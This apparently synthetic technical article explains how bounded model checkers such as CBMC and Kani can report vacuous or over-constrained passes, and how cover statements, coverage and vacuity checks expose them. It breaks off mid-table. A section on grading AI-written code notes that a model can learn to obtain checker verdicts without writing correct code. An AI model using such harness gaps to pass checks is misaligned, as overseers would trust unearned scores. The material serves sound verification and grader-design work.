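# Proof harness assumptions and vacuous passes when model checkers grade code

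## How a proof harness works and how it can pass without checking anything

Bounded model checking searches every execution of a program up to a set length, either to find errors or to show that certain errors cannot occur. A bounded model checker takes source code and conditions that must hold, and returns either an input that breaks a condition or a verdict of success. CBMC does this for C programs. Kani, an open-source tool from Amazon Web Services, uses CBMC's engine to do the same for Rust.

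Engineers usually run a model checker on one function at a time, the target function, and rarely on a whole program. To do this, they write a proof harness, a short program that creates the inputs, sets up whatever else the function depends on, and calls the function. Some papers call the harness a unit proof because it resembles a unit test. The harness determines which executions the checker considers, so the verdict depends on the harness as much as on the function.

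This now matters beyond engineering teams because researchers use bounded model checkers to judge AI-written code. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026), a comparison of AI-written and human C++ code, uses a checker called ESBMC and cites earlier work in which Tihanyi and colleagues ran ESBMC on FormAI, a large collection of AI-generated C programs. A clean verdict from such a tool is often a much better grade than a passed test suite, but it can also come from a harness under which no execution reached the condition being checked.

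### From program to formula

An ordinary test runs a function on one input. A fuzzer runs it on millions of generated inputs but leaves the rest untested. A bounded model checker translates the code into one large logical formula without running it, then passes the formula to a solver, a program that determines whether any choice of values makes the formula true.

Kroening, Schrammel and Tautschnig (2023), in *The C Bounded Model Checker*, show this on a small C function for computing absolute values. It copies a 32-bit input x into y, replaces y by −x if x is negative, and returns y. With no further options, CBMC printed that it had generated zero conditions and, on the next line, "VERIFICATION SUCCESSFUL". The function contained no assertion, meaning a condition that must hold in every execution that reaches it, so CBMC had nothing to check, and Kroening and colleagues call the verdict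 vacuous. They then switched on a built-in check for arithmetic overflow, which makes CBMC insert an assertion at the negation. The solver now had to find a negative x whose negation does not fit into 32 bits. The only such value is −2,147,483,648, because the largest positive 32-bit integer is 2,147,483,647. The solver found it in about four milliseconds, and CBMC printed it as a counterexample, with the steps leading from the input to the overflow.

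For the general case, Delmas, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Kani*, give the formula

SSA(Pₖ) ∧ (¬φ₁ ∨ ¬φ₂ ∨ …)

Here Pₖ is the program with its loops copied out k times. SSA (static single assignment) rewrites the program so that every assignment creates a fresh variable, which turns lines of code into equations. The φs are the assertions, and the symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not". A solution to the formula is an execution of Pₖ in which some assertion fails. If no solution exists, every assertion holds in every execution that the formula describes.

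Delmas and colleagues report a case that shows the appeal of model checking. A function in s2n-quic, Amazon's implementation of the network protocol QUIC, calculates how many bytes of data fit into a packet. A fuzzer ran it 16,777,216 times over more than ten minutes and found no failure. Kani found one in 20 seconds. The failing inputs lay near the point where a length field grows from one byte to two, and nothing steered the fuzzer's random mutations toward that point.

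### What goes into a harness

A harness begins with nondeterministic inputs, which can take any value their type allows. Kani's tutorial *Nondeterministic variables* turns an arbitrary integer into a rating: 0 becomes One, 1 becomes Two, and every other integer becomes Three. Kani examines all three ratings, whereas a random number generator would produce Three practically every time.

Real callers seldom pass every value that a type allows, though, and a function may reasonably expect them to meet certain conditions, called preconditions. The harness expresses a precondition with an assume statement. If the condition is false, the assume statement discards the execution without reporting a failure. For example, C has no type for the integers from 1 to 100, so *Modeling with Assumptions*, in CBMC's CProver manual, creates an arbitrary unsigned integer and then assumes that it lies in that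 range. An assume statement affects only the assertions after it, so asserting that x equals 100 and assuming it one line later still produces a failure.

Function models and loop bounds keep the formula manageable. A function model, or stub, is a simplified stand-in for a function that the engineer leaves out of the check, such as a network call or a cryptographic routine. A loop bound sets how many copies of each loop body go into the formula.

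The two tools use different syntax for all this. The rows below use a function `inc` that adds 1 to its argument. The example is from *Small Harnesses, Default Checks, Limited Coverage* (Kolyakov, Calvo and colleagues, 2026), with generic names for the function model.

| Part of the harness | CBMC (C) | Kani (Rust) |
|---|---|---|
| Nondeterministic input | `unsigned x = nondet_uint();` | `let x: u32 = kani::any();` |
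| Assume statement | `__CPROVER_assume(x < 100);` | `kani::assume(x < 100);` |
| Call to the target function | `unsigned y = inc(x);` | `let y = inc(x);` |
| Assertion | `__CPROVER_assert(y == x + 1, "...");` | `assert!(y == x + 1);` |
| Function model | link a replacement for `f` into the build | `#[kani::stub(f, g)]` |
| Loop bound | `--unwind 5` on the command line | `#[kani::unwind(5)]` |

### One table lookup under three harnesses

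Take a function that reads a table of 16 entries at an 8-bit index and never checks the index:

```c
int table[16];
int lookup(uint8_t i) { return table[i]; }

void harness(void) {
  uint8_t i = nondet_uint8_t();
  /* an assume statement may go here */
  lookup(i);
}
```

An 8-bit index has 256 possible values, 0 to 255, of which only 0 to 15 are valid. CBMC inserts the assertion that the index is below 16, so the engineer doesn't have to write it.

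The open harness is the version with the comment left as it is. The solver looks for an i with i ≥ 16, and 240 values qualify. Verification fails, and CBMC prints one of them as a counterexample.

Adding `__CPROVER_assume(i < 16)` restricts the harness to in-range values of i. To report a failure, the solver would have to find an i that satisfies both i < 16 and i ≥ 16. None exists, so verification succeeds, but it covers only the 16 inputs that were already safe.

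Suppose instead that the condition reads `i < 16 && i > 16`, perhaps because someone combined two requirements and reversed one comparison. The solver then searches for an `i` that is below 16, above 16 and out of bounds. Again there is none, so CBMC prints the same success message as before, although this time it checked no inputs.

Both successes come from a formula without solutions, but the contradiction sits in a different place. Write A for the assumptions, B for the behaviour of the program and P for the assertion. The checker looks for values that satisfy

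A ∧ B ∧ ¬P

With the in-range harness, A ∧ B has 16 solutions, and only adding ¬P rules them out. A ∧ B has no solutions under the impossible harness, so P makes no difference. Putting `assert(false)` before the call to `lookup` shows this difference. Since `false` never holds, ¬P is always true and the formula reduces to A ∧ B, so any execution that reaches that line triggers a failure.

| Assume statement | Indices left | Out of bounds among them | Verdict on the table read | Verdict on `assert(false)` |
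|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (open) | 256 | 240 | fails | fails |
| `i < 16` (in-range) | 16 | 0 | passes | fails |
| `i < 16 && i > 16` (impossible) | 0 | 0 | passes | passes |

A vacuous pass is a success verdict that occurs because no execution reached the assertion. The CProver manual gives a shorter example, in which a program assumes x > 0, then assumes x < 0, and the assertion that 0 equals 1 passes. Delmas and colleagues caution with their first harness that people should review assumptions as carefully as the code itself, because `assume(false)` makes any proof vacuously true.

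Contradictions in real harnesses are harder to spot than `i < 16 && i > 16`. Rust's `NonZeroU32` integer type excludes 0, and Kani respects this when it creates a nondeterministic value of that type. A single line assuming the value is 0 would therefore make the whole proof vacuous, even though nothing in the line itself looks wrong. Kolyakov and colleagues found a harness in a published Rust library that excluded every input because of a predicate that is always true. The contradiction can also lie between the assumptions and the code. If a function returns immediately for empty buffers and the harness fixes the buffer length at 0, every assertion after that early return passes vacuously, while any assertion before it is actually checked. Vacuity is therefore a property of a single assertion under a given harness, and one run can include both real and vacuous passes.

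Whether the in-range harness is a problem depends on code outside the example. If the only caller computes the index as `key & 15`, which always gives a number from 0 to 15, the assumption is true of the program and the harness is legitimate. But if another caller passes a byte straight from a network packet, the harness excludes the 240 values that an attacker would try. A harness that excludes inputs or states that can occur in real use is over-constrained. The impossible harness is the most extreme case. Usually, though, the checker still examines many executions under an over-constrained harness, so `assert(false)` fails as it should.

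The two faults therefore need different remedies. A tool can detect a vacuous pass from the harness and the code alone, by determining whether A ∧ B has a solution. Cover statements, which make the checker search for an execution that reaches a given line, do roughly this. Judging whether `i < 16` is a fair assumption also requires looking at the callers. *CBMC as proof*, a chapter of the CBMC training material, suggests checking at run time that the assumptions hold at all call sites, or proving it with CBMC. Kani supports such proofs through function contracts. The engineer attaches the precondition to the function, here as `#[kani::requires(i < 16)]`. When Kani checks `lookup`, it assumes the condition. When it later checks a caller, using the contract in place of `lookup`, it asserts the condition at the call, so a caller that passes 200 fails, whereas a plain assume statement in a harness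 adds no check on callers.

### Restrictions without an assume statement

Engineers have good reasons to restrict inputs. *Towards Agentic Proof Harness Engineering* (Shanmuganathan, Richter and Wehrheim, 2026) requires a sound harness to over-approximate real use, meaning it must allow at least every input, program state and behaviour of other functions that can occur in the actual system. But if a harness allows much more than that, the checker reports failures that could never happen. In the paper's trials on two C projects, curl and libuv, a filter for overly loose function models prevented 11 false alarms. A harness that is too tight is harder to notice than one that is too loose, because it produces a success message, which people have little reason to investigate, instead of a failure and a trace that someone has to deal with.

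Solver time is another reason to restrict a harness's inputs. Delmas and colleagues tried to check Euclid's algorithm for greatest common divisors on all pairs of positive 64-bit integers. The check had not finished after an hour, even though the loop needs at most 93 rounds. In another of their experiments, an AI coding assistant wrote harnesses for Hifitime, a Rust library for time calculations, and at first allowed every possible point in time. One of the library's time scales brought the sine function into the formula, the solver ran out of time, and the assistant restricted the harness to a single scale, International Atomic Time. The repair is sensible, but a pass then covers only that scale.

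This restriction is visible in the text of the harness, but often restrictions are not, and the most common of these are limits on size. The training chapter *Proof assumptions* points out that if a harness models a network packet as a buffer of at most 1,024 bytes, CBMC has shown the function safe only for packets up to that size. Even `malloc(size)` with an arbitrary `size` is limited to the largest object that CBMC can represent. A harness that stores a length in a structure and then allocates a buffer of exactly that length implicitly assumes that the two always agree, which a hostile sender would make false. In Kani, the engineer has to set a size limit for collections that can grow. The Kani tutorial warns that these limits must be very small, since its example already takes a couple of minutes when the inventory starts with two entries instead of none.

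The model of memory allocation can also restrict a proof. In C, `malloc` returns a null pointer when memory runs out, and code that doesn't check for this will crash. Before version 6, CBMC assumed by default that `malloc` never fails, so the formula included no execution in which it returned null, and CBMC could not detect the missing check. Debian's *cbmc* manual page lists failing allocation among the defaults from version 6.0 on, and the option `--no-malloc-may-fail` turns it off. Shanmuganathan and colleagues still used version 5.95.1 for their 2026 experiments.

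Function models can narrow a check even further because they replace code that the checker does not analyze. In an example from *Proof harnesses*, also part of the CBMC training material, a function receives a number from the network and asserts that it is positive. The check fails when the model of the network can return any integer, but passes when an added assume statement limits the model to positive integers. This is correct if the real network delivers only positive integers; otherwise, the check passes with the bug still in the code. When CBMC cannot find a function's body, it prints a warning and supplies its own model, which returns an arbitrary value and changes nothing else. *Proof assumptions* notes that almost no C function behaves that way.

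Shanmuganathan and colleagues describe a counter whose function `add` passes its argument through another function, `toAdd`, and then asserts that the counter has grown by an amount between 0 and some maximum. `toAdd` returns a number in that range for all but one of the 65,536 possible arguments. For the most negative argument, −32,768, it may return a negative number, for much the same reason that the absolute-value function failed at its most negative input. A model of `toAdd` that leaves out this case looks reasonable but hides the only violation. Kani checks that a hand-written model has the same argument and return types as the original, but not that it behaves the same way.

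A harness can also miss failures that depend on program state or the order of calls. *Proof harnesses* includes a function that increments a global counter, adds it to the argument, and asserts that the result is one more than the argument. The assertion holds on the first call, when the counter goes from 0 to 1, so a harness that leaves the counter at its starting value checks only that call. Giving the counter an arbitrary value exposes the failure. *Pre-QED* (2026) describes the same problem in a proof about a library. The proof passed because its harness made one fixed sequence of calls, but an out-of-bounds read occurred only when a program called `h_read()` repeatedly on the same handle.

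Loop bounds deserve the most attention because they can produce a fully vacuous pass even when the harness has no assume statement. The CProver manual's *Understanding Loop Unwinding* explains that with a bound of five, the formula contains five nested copies of the loop body. If unwinding assertions are on, CBMC also asserts that the loop has ended by then, and an execution that needs a sixth iteration makes the assertion fail. If they are off, CBMC drops that execution. *CBMC Algorithm*, a set of DePaul University course slides, shows the result as code. In its example, a loop that counts from x up to y is copied three times and followed by the line `if (i<y) { assume (false); }`, so only executions in which y exceeds x by three or less survive.

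An assertion after a long loop can go unchecked in this way. The CProver manual gives a loop of 10,000 rounds followed by `assert(0)`, which should always fail. With any small bound, no execution reaches the assertion. In the training chapter *Loop unwinding*, a program fills an array of arbitrary length with zeros and then checks them. CBMC reports success with a bound of 11, but failure once unwinding assertions are turned on.

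Recent versions have made this harder to do by accident. Unwinding assertions are on by default from CBMC 6.0, and Kani also reports a failure if the bound is too low. If someone turns them off, CBMC warns that the result may be unsound, but anyone who reads only the last line of the output will miss the warning. CPAchecker, another verification tool, is stricter. According to its guide, *Software Verification with CPAchecker 3.0* (2024), the verdict is "unknown" if a bounded check finds no error but has not fully unrolled the loops.

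### Whose grade is it?

If an AI model submitted the table example's `lookup` as its answer to a programming task, the same function would fail under the open harness but pass under the in-range and impossible harnesses. A legitimate way to pass is to put the bounds check in the function. *CBMC as proof* demonstrates this with a 20-entry buffer and a signed index. The first repair checked only the upper limit, and CBMC found the negative indices. A repair that checked both limits passed without any assumption about the index. A grader that records only pass or fail cannot distinguish the repaired function from the unrepaired one under a harness whose assumptions hide the bug. The impossible harness is worse because it passes every function body, including one that reads or writes anywhere in memory.

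Failures can also be wrongly attributed to the generated code. *Decalage* (2026) ran ESBMC on C++ code from four small language models and recorded where each violated condition was located. In one round, 96 of 123 violations were inside ESBMC's own simplified models of the C++ library, and the study did not count those as defects in the generated code. The other 27 were in the generated code, so counting all 123 would have made the number of failures more than four times as high.

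*Conditional Model Checking* (2011) proposed an accurate way to word such results: if the program fulfils the stated assumptions, then it satisfies the specification. It also observed that many tools leave the assumptions implicit. An engineer who wrote the harness can remember them, but a benchmark score or a training signal doesn't record them. According to *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), training on automatically checkable outcomes has become the dominant way to improve language models after their initial training, and methods of this kind reward the checker's verdict, which a model can learn to obtain without writing correct code. When the checker is CBMC or Kani, that verdict applies to the code and the harness together, but the score is assigned to the code alone.

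## Cover statements, reachability results and line coverage in Kani and CBMC

Putting `assert(false)` into a harness shows whether any execution reaches that line, but it makes the run fail whenever the harness works as intended. A cover statement performs the same search without causing that failure. The engineer picks a line and a condition, and the checker looks for an execution in which the condition holds at that line. Kani has had a macro for this, `kani::cover!`, since version 0.18. The macro's design document, *Cover statement*, gives vacuous passes in over-constrained harnesses as the main reason for adding it.

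The document's first example is a harness that picks an arbitrary length, assumes it is below 5, and adds that many arbitrary integers to an empty list. A cover statement then checks whether the list can have five elements. The loop adds at most four, so Kani cannot satisfy the cover. An engineer who meant to allow five elements but typed `<` instead of `<=` would find the mistake this way, while the harness's assertions would still pass.

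### Turning an assertion around

For an assertion P, the checker looks for values that satisfy A ∧ B ∧ ¬P, where A stands for the assumptions and B for the behaviour of the program. For a cover statement with condition C, the formula is

A ∧ B ∧ C

Covering a condition C and asserting ¬C produce the same formula, so Kani can reuse its existing support for assertions. If the solver finds a solution, the assertion fails and the cover is satisfied. Kani's developers call the two constructs inverses in the blog post that introduced the cover macro. Before the macro existed, engineers asserted ¬C by hand, and the run failed whenever C was possible.

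Kani translates a cover statement with condition C into two assertions. The first, `assert(false)`, tests whether any execution reaches the line, and the second, which asserts ¬C, tests whether C can be true there. With only the second, a formula without solutions could mean either that the line is unreachable or that C is always false when it is reached.

| `assert(false)` | `assert(!C)` | Result of the cover | Meaning |
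|---|---|---|---|
| fails | fails | SATISFIED | some execution reaches the line with C true |
| fails | holds | UNSATISFIABLE | executions reach the line, but C is false in all of them |
| holds | holds | UNREACHABLE | no execution reaches the line |

If an engineer leaves the condition out, Kani uses `true` for C. Both assertions are then the same, so Kani reports a bare `kani::cover!()` as SATISFIED or UNREACHABLE, never as UNSATISFIABLE.

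The blog post illustrates the macro by checking whether any 16-bit integer above 8 has a cube of 8 when multiplication wraps around at 65,536. Kani reports SATISFIED and can supply an example, such as 16,386. When the developers checked for an integer above 27 whose cube is 27, Kani reported UNSATISFIABLE, which amounts to a proof that none exists.

A SATISFIED cover needs only one execution, but UNSATISFIABLE and UNREACHABLE are claims about every execution, so they require a complete search. If a loop bound is too low, or if an execution reaches Rust code that Kani does not support, Kani reports UNDETERMINED instead of either one.

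### Unreachable assertions

Kani also checks whether many ordinary assertions are reachable. Kani's *Verification results* lists `assert!` and related macros, as well as checks for array bounds, division by zero, and overflow in arithmetic or negation. In its example, x is 5 and y is 7, and an assertion is inside a branch that requires x > y. Kani marks the assertion UNREACHABLE instead of SUCCESS and counts it as a pass.

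Nothing is wrong with that harness. Large programs contain many branches that a given harness has no reason to enter, and the sample summary in the same documentation has 41 unreachable checks out of 786. The summary would look the same if an assumption had cut off all 41, so someone would have to go through the list and decide which checks should have been reachable.

An engineer who writes a cover statement has already made that decision, because they expect some execution to satisfy it. Kani's documentation therefore treats the two cases differently and warns that an unreachable or unsatisfiable cover "may indicate an incomplete proof".

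The reachability check also has gaps. For instance, it does not cover the checks on raw pointers, which matter in unsafe Rust code. If the table function from the previous section read its table through a raw pointer, the contradictory harness would produce a plain SUCCESS for the pointer check. The documentation states that SUCCESS can be vacuous in this way.

### Why an unsatisfied cover does not fail the run

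By default, an unsatisfied cover statement does not affect Kani's overall verdict, because harnesses can share code. Suppose an engineer adds a cover statement to a function `foo` while working on a harness that calls `foo`. A second harness in the same project never calls `foo`, so it cannot satisfy the cover, and the designers did not want that harness to fail because of an unrelated statement.

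The reason makes sense for engineers who read the whole report. But the sample summary with the 41 unreachable checks also lists 0 of 1 cover properties satisfied, and its last line is still `VERIFICATION:- SUCCESSFUL`. A grader that reads only that line gives the code full marks, even if the unsatisfied cover was the only statement in the harness that could reveal a vacuous pass.

The design document describes an option, `--fail-uncoverable`, that would fail the run if any cover was unsatisfied. Anyone building a grader on it should first check that their version has it. Kani's *Global Conditions*, the companion design for verdicts that depend on several results at once, links only to a proof of concept. That code dates from June 2023 and was still a draft in Kani's *Pull requests* in May 2024. Kani's *Releases* for versions 0.58 to 0.67 do not mention the option.

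Kani's developers also considered a separate cover macro, which carolynzech (2024) proposed in *cover_or_fail! macro*, that would fail the run if Kani could not satisfy it. Kani analyzes only the code that a harness can call, so if the macro were in a function that the harness never called, Kani would skip it and verification would succeed when it should fail. The developers discussed scanning the whole code base for skipped statements, but this would slow Kani down for everyone. They also discussed allowing the macro only inside harnesses, which one of them thought would make it too limited to be useful. carolynzech closed the proposal in September 2024 because it needed more design work.

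For now, a grader has to read the result of each cover statement. It should also keep a list of the covers it expects, because a summary that shows three of three covers satisfied may omit a fourth that Kani skipped.

Engineers can get a failing verdict with `#[kani::should_panic]`, an existing Kani attribute for harnesses that are supposed to fail. They can write a second harness with the same assumptions followed by `assert!(false)` and mark it with this attribute. If the assumptions contradict each other, the expected failure never happens and Kani rejects the run. Both harnesses should take their assumptions from one shared function, or somebody will eventually change the assumptions in one and forget the other.

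### A harness that lost the last element

The longest example in Kani's blog post is an over-constrained harness that passes, and the mistake is easy to make. The target function generates arrays in which the last element of every slice (a contiguous part of the array) is at least as large as the sum of the elements before it in that slice. The array [5, 5, 20, 32] has this property. The harness generates a five-element array, calls a helper named `any_slice` to pick an arbitrary slice, and asserts the property for that slice.

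The helper chooses two arbitrary positions, `start` and `end`. It assumes that `end` is less than the length of the array and that `start` is at most `end`. It returns the elements from `start` up to but not including `end`. Verification succeeds.

The developers then added two cover statements to check whether `any_slice` can return an empty slice and whether it can return the whole array. Kani reported the first as satisfied and the second as UNSATISFIABLE. The slice stops just before index `end`, which is at most 4, so it never contains the fifth element.

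Verification still succeeded when the generated array was replaced with [5, 8, 20, 57, 70], which breaks the rule because 20 + 57 is 77, more than 70. It succeeded because every slice that breaks the rule ends with the 70, which the helper leaves out.

The first repair kept both assumptions and made the slice include the element at `end`. The slice could then span the whole array but could no longer be empty, so the cover statement for the empty slice, which had been satisfied before, became UNSATISFIABLE. Two further versions satisfied both cover statements.

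| Version of `any_slice` | Assumptions | Slice | Empty slice | Whole array | Faulty array |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | `end < 5`, `start <= end` | excludes `end` | SATISFIED | UNSATISFIABLE | passes |
| first repair | `end < 5`, `start <= end` | includes `end` | UNSATISFIABLE | SATISFIED | fails |
| second repair | `end < 5`, `start <= end + 1` | includes `end` | SATISFIED | SATISFIED | fails |
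| alternative repair | `end <= 5`, `start <= end` | excludes `end` | SATISFIED | SATISFIED | fails |

The first repair is a good reason to keep cover statements in a harness after they have served their original purpose. The empty-slice cover seemed redundant once Kani reported it as satisfied, but it revealed a mistake in the next edit.

The post suggests adding a cover for each possible length from 0 to 5. That is more thorough, but it would still miss some errors because the length covers don't check where a slice begins. A helper that always started at the first element could return slices of all six lengths, and it would pass the array [−50, 8, 20, 57, 70]. Two slices of that array break the rule, [20, 57, 70] and [8, 20, 57, 70], and both start after the first element.

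### From a satisfied cover to a unit test

When Kani satisfies a cover, it has found concrete input values, which its concrete playback feature can turn into an ordinary Rust unit test. Kani's *Concrete Playback* describes two modes, one that prints the test and one that inserts it into the source file. The command `cargo kani playback` then runs the test.

In the blog post's example, a function builds an internet address from an 8-bit host number, and the code that follows has a branch for the IPv6 version of localhost. The developer isn't sure that this branch can run, and can check by putting a cover statement with no condition inside it. If Kani reports UNREACHABLE, the branch is dead code, because the harness allows all 256 host numbers, and the developer can replace it with an assertion. If Kani reports SATISFIED, playback produces a test that enters the branch, and the project probably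 had no such test before.

The "dead code" conclusion depends on the harness not restricting the host number. If the harness had assumed host numbers below 10, the same result would mean only that none of those ten values leads to the branch.

A generated test also helps a reviewer check the harness, because its values show what kind of input the assumptions allow. The reviewer can then judge whether a real caller might send similar input.

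An unsatisfied cover gives no example values to inspect. ZipCPU (2022), a blog about hardware verification, where engineers use cover statements in the same way, describes this as a constant difficulty and recommends covering the intermediate steps to find where the problem starts. In a proof harness, that means putting a cover statement with no condition after each assume statement. The first one reported as UNREACHABLE comes right after the assumption that ruled out the last remaining inputs. That assumption may be correct, and the mistake may be in an earlier one that contradicts it.

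### What line coverage measures

Writing cover statements takes thought, but CBMC can run a similar check on a whole program automatically. According to CBMC's *Coverage checking*, the engineer runs the tool a second time with `--cover location`. CBMC divides the program into basic blocks, which are stretches of code without jumps, and the solver determines whether any input can reach each block by any path. A companion program, CBMC viewer, shows the source code with reachable lines in green and the others in red.

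CBMC's report resembles the coverage report of a test suite, but a red line means that no input allowed by the harness can reach that line within the loop bounds, not just that no test ran it.

According to the documentation, unexpectedly low coverage usually means that the harness models too little program state or restricts its values too much. Programmers mostly write branches that some input can enter, so if the solver proves that no input can enter a branch, the harness has probably excluded the inputs that would. A branch can also be unreachable for harmless reasons, such as handling a configuration that the project never uses, so an engineer still has to check each line marked red.

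CBMC's coverage run cannot be combined with unwinding assertions, which check that a loop has finished within its bound. A line after a long loop may therefore be marked as unreached only because the bound was too small, and the coverage run does not report this. The coverage run can also take longer than checking the properties, because a program may have far more blocks than properties.

Kani has an experimental coverage report. Its developers first relied on CBMC viewer, but CBMC and Rust's compiler define basic blocks differently, and source locations were sometimes missing. Kani's *Line coverage* proposed placing a hidden `assert(false)` before every statement and rating each line FULL, PARTIAL or NONE by how many of these assertions an execution could reach. In 2024 Kani moved from line-based to source-based coverage.

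The *Coverage* chapter of Kani's tutorial shows how a coverage report can reveal a tightened assumption. Its harness passes a 32-bit number below 4,096 to `estimate_size`, and every line of the function is rated FULL. When the reader lowers the limit to 2,048, line 24 drops to NONE because it runs only for numbers of 2,048 or more.

The harness with full coverage checks only 4,096 of the roughly 4.3 billion values of a 32-bit unsigned integer, or one in 1,048,576, because its assumption excludes the rest. Full coverage means that at least one permitted input reaches each line. Coverage would still be full if the function failed on an input of 5,000, which the assumption excludes.

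### The three table harnesses again

All of these checks can be applied to the function that reads a table of 16 entries at an unchecked 8-bit index. In Kani, the harness with two cover statements looks like this:

```rust
let i: u8 = kani::any();
/* an assume statement may go here */
kani::cover!();           // does any index get past the assumption?
kani::cover!(i >= 16);    // does an out-of-range index get past it?
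lookup(i);
```

The cover statements have to come after the assume statement, because an assumption restricts only what follows it. If they came before the assume statement, both would be SATISFIED under all three harnesses.

| Check | No assumption (open) | `i < 16` (in-range) | `i < 16 && i > 16` (impossible) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kani's bounds check on the table read | FAILURE | SUCCESS | UNREACHABLE |
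| `kani::cover!()` | SATISFIED | SATISFIED | UNREACHABLE |
| `kani::cover!(i >= 16)` | SATISFIED | UNSATISFIABLE | UNREACHABLE |
| Coverage of the line in `lookup` | reached | reached | not reached |
| Overall verdict | fails | passes | passes |

The impossible harness is easy to catch without knowing what the function is for, because the bare cover, line coverage and the status of the bounds check all expose it. A grader could add a bare cover to every harness it receives and reject any harness in which that cover is unreachable.

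Only the cover statement for `i >= 16` shows that the in-range harness excludes out-of-range indices. Line coverage does not, because `lookup` has a single line, which index 3 reaches just as index 200 would. Line coverage can reveal an excluded input only if the code has a branch for that input, and the bug here is that the programmer forgot to write one.

A grader that rewards high line coverage can rank a faulty submission above a correct one. Suppose one submission is the faulty `lookup` and the other is a correct version that begins with `if (i >= 16) return -1;`. Both pass under the in-range harness. The harness covers every line of the faulty version, but no permitted input reaches the `return -1` in the correct version, so its coverage is lower.

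A cover statement finds only the exclusions its author thought to check, so the useful one here has to come from someone who thinks of large indices. The author of the assumption is badly placed to write it, because someone who believes that callers never pass 16 or more has no reason to check for such indices, and would regard UNSATISFIABLE as the right answer if they did.

Choosing cover conditions from the input's type, without regard to the assumptions, relies less on the author's imagination. Kani's blog post suggests trying the empty array and a pair of equal integers, and the smallest and largest values of a type are also worth covering. Covering `i == 255` would have exposed the in-range harness even if the author had not suspected the number 16. A harness that excluded only the index 200 would still go undetected.

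### Reaching a line and checking it

Even a harness that excludes nothing can satisfy every cover statement and reach full coverage while checking very little. For example, the absolute-value function from the previous section contains no assertion. When it is run without the overflow check, coverage is still complete and any bare cover statement is satisfied, because an execution can reach each of its lines.

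*Static coverage in deductive software verification* observes that most techniques for finding faults in specifications detect only vacuous proofs, usually by trying to prove a contradiction at various points in the program. A bare cover statement does much the same. The paper contrasts these techniques with an older, stricter definition of coverage from model-checking research, which counts part of a system as covered only if changing it could make verification fail. By that definition, no line of the absolute-value function was covered.

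Delmas and colleagues state that Kani's guarantees hold only if the harness adequately covers the function's inputs, the contracts are correct, and the loop bounds or loop contracts are sufficient. They also warn that a contract can be vacuous. If its postcondition is simply `true`, any function fulfils it, and the proof may pass without catching a bug.

Their partial answer is to check a function against its inverse. In Hifitime, the Rust time library, they converted a duration to nanoseconds and back and required the result to equal the original. The check exposed a sign error in the conversion, which was fixed by changing one character. An existing test asserted the wrong value and also had to be corrected. But the error affected only negative durations of more than a century, so the check would have passed if the harness had assumed that durations are positive.

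## Automatic sanity checks in temporal logic, Certora and Dafny

Some tools automatically derive checks similar to cover statements from the assertion itself. The idea comes from hardware verification, where engineers state requirements in temporal logic, a notation for how a system may behave over time. Many requirements have the form "if A happens, B must follow", which holds trivially in a system where A never happens. Beatty and Bryant described this problem in 1994 and called it antecedent failure.

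Three years later, Beer and colleagues at IBM's Haifa laboratory reported that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, as Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010) recount in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*. According to Beer and colleagues, these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment.

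### Replacing part of a formula

Beer and colleagues defined vacuity in a way that a tool can test. A formula that holds in a system is vacuous in one of its parts if it still holds whatever other formula takes that part's place. Consider the requirement that a grant eventually follows every request:

AG(req ⇒ AF grant)

AG means "in every reachable state" and AF means "sooner or later, on every path". In a system without requests, `req` is false in every state, so the implication is always true. Any other claim could replace `AF grant` without changing the verdict, which makes the formula vacuous in `AF grant`.

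A tool can't try every replacement, but one is enough if the part occurs only once in the formula. The tool replaces `AF grant` with `false` because that is the hardest claim to satisfy. The formula becomes AG(req ⇒ false), which holds only if no reachable state has a request. If the new formula also passes, the original pass was vacuous. If it fails, the counterexample is an execution that contains a request. Putting `assert(false)` into a proof harness makes the same substitution, with the assumptions in place of `req`.

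Beer and colleagues had an efficient algorithm for detecting vacuity in a restricted set of formulas. Kupferman and Vardi extended detection to more expressive logics and argued for examining the parts of a formula more closely. In the request example, that would mean also testing `req`. Because `req` is the condition of an implication, replacing it with `true` makes the requirement hardest to satisfy, giving AG(AF grant). If the system passes this check, it keeps issuing grants whether or not anyone requests them, and the condition was unnecessary.

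The definition has trouble with parts that occur more than once, and Armoni and colleagues showed that irrelevant changes to a system can affect the result. Suppose a system stays in a single state forever, and the requirement is that if p is true now, it is also true in the next step. Nothing ever changes, so the requirement holds whatever replaces p, which makes it vacuous in p. Now add a blinking light unconnected to p. Replacing p with "the light is on" makes the requirement fail, so it no longer counts as vacuous, even though p behaves exactly as before.

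Gurfinkel and Chechik's own definition avoids this. Detecting a vacuous pass under this definition is no harder than ordinary model checking for a large class of formulas that includes the request example, but it is much harder for some others.

More thorough detection may not be worth the wait, though. In *Vacuity in practice*, Ben-David, Copty and colleagues cite studies in which engineers did not regard every detected vacuity as a problem, and they warn that users may wait a long time for results that don't interest them. This seems to conflict with the "always" in the IBM report. That may partly be because the two groups counted different things, since later definitions of vacuity flag more than the failures IBM saw in first runs.

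False alarms matter less when a program reads the warnings. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a system in which AI models translate mathematics into a language that a computer can check. The system replaces a theorem's goal with an opaque conclusion, about which nothing is known, and tests whether the old proof still compiles. If it does, the proof never depended on the goal, most likely because the theorem's hypotheses contradict each other. The developers added this test after a theorem about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals was found to have contradictory hypotheses, even though an earlier check had judged its translation faithful. They made their checks strict because they would rather flag a correct statement than miss an incorrect one.

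### Certora's sanity levels

Certora makes a verifier for smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. Its users write rules, which work much like proof harnesses, and a `require` statement in a rule is an assume statement. Certora's *Vacuity*, a tutorial chapter, has a contract that stores an amount for each user and a function `sub` that subtracts from it. One of its rules comes down to three lines:

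```
require amount > amounts(user);
sub(user, amount);
assert false;
```

The verifier reports this rule as verified. The `require` statement makes the subtraction go below zero, so the Solidity contract reverts, abandoning the call and undoing its effects. By default, Certora ignores executions that revert, so none is left to reach `assert false`. The tutorial then calls `sub` in a mode that includes executions that revert, and asserts that the call reverted. That rule also passes, this time because its assertion is true.

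Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks* describes a less obvious case. A rule calls `deposit` and then `transfer`, passing both the same variable, whose contents include the amount of money sent with the call. `deposit` reverts if this amount is zero, and `transfer` reverts if it is nonzero. Either call can succeed alone, but no amount lets both succeed, so no execution reaches the assertion. Giving each call its own variable fixes the rule.

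The option `--rule_sanity` detects both faults. It has three levels:

| Level | Check | What it flags | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| `none` | no checks | nothing | |
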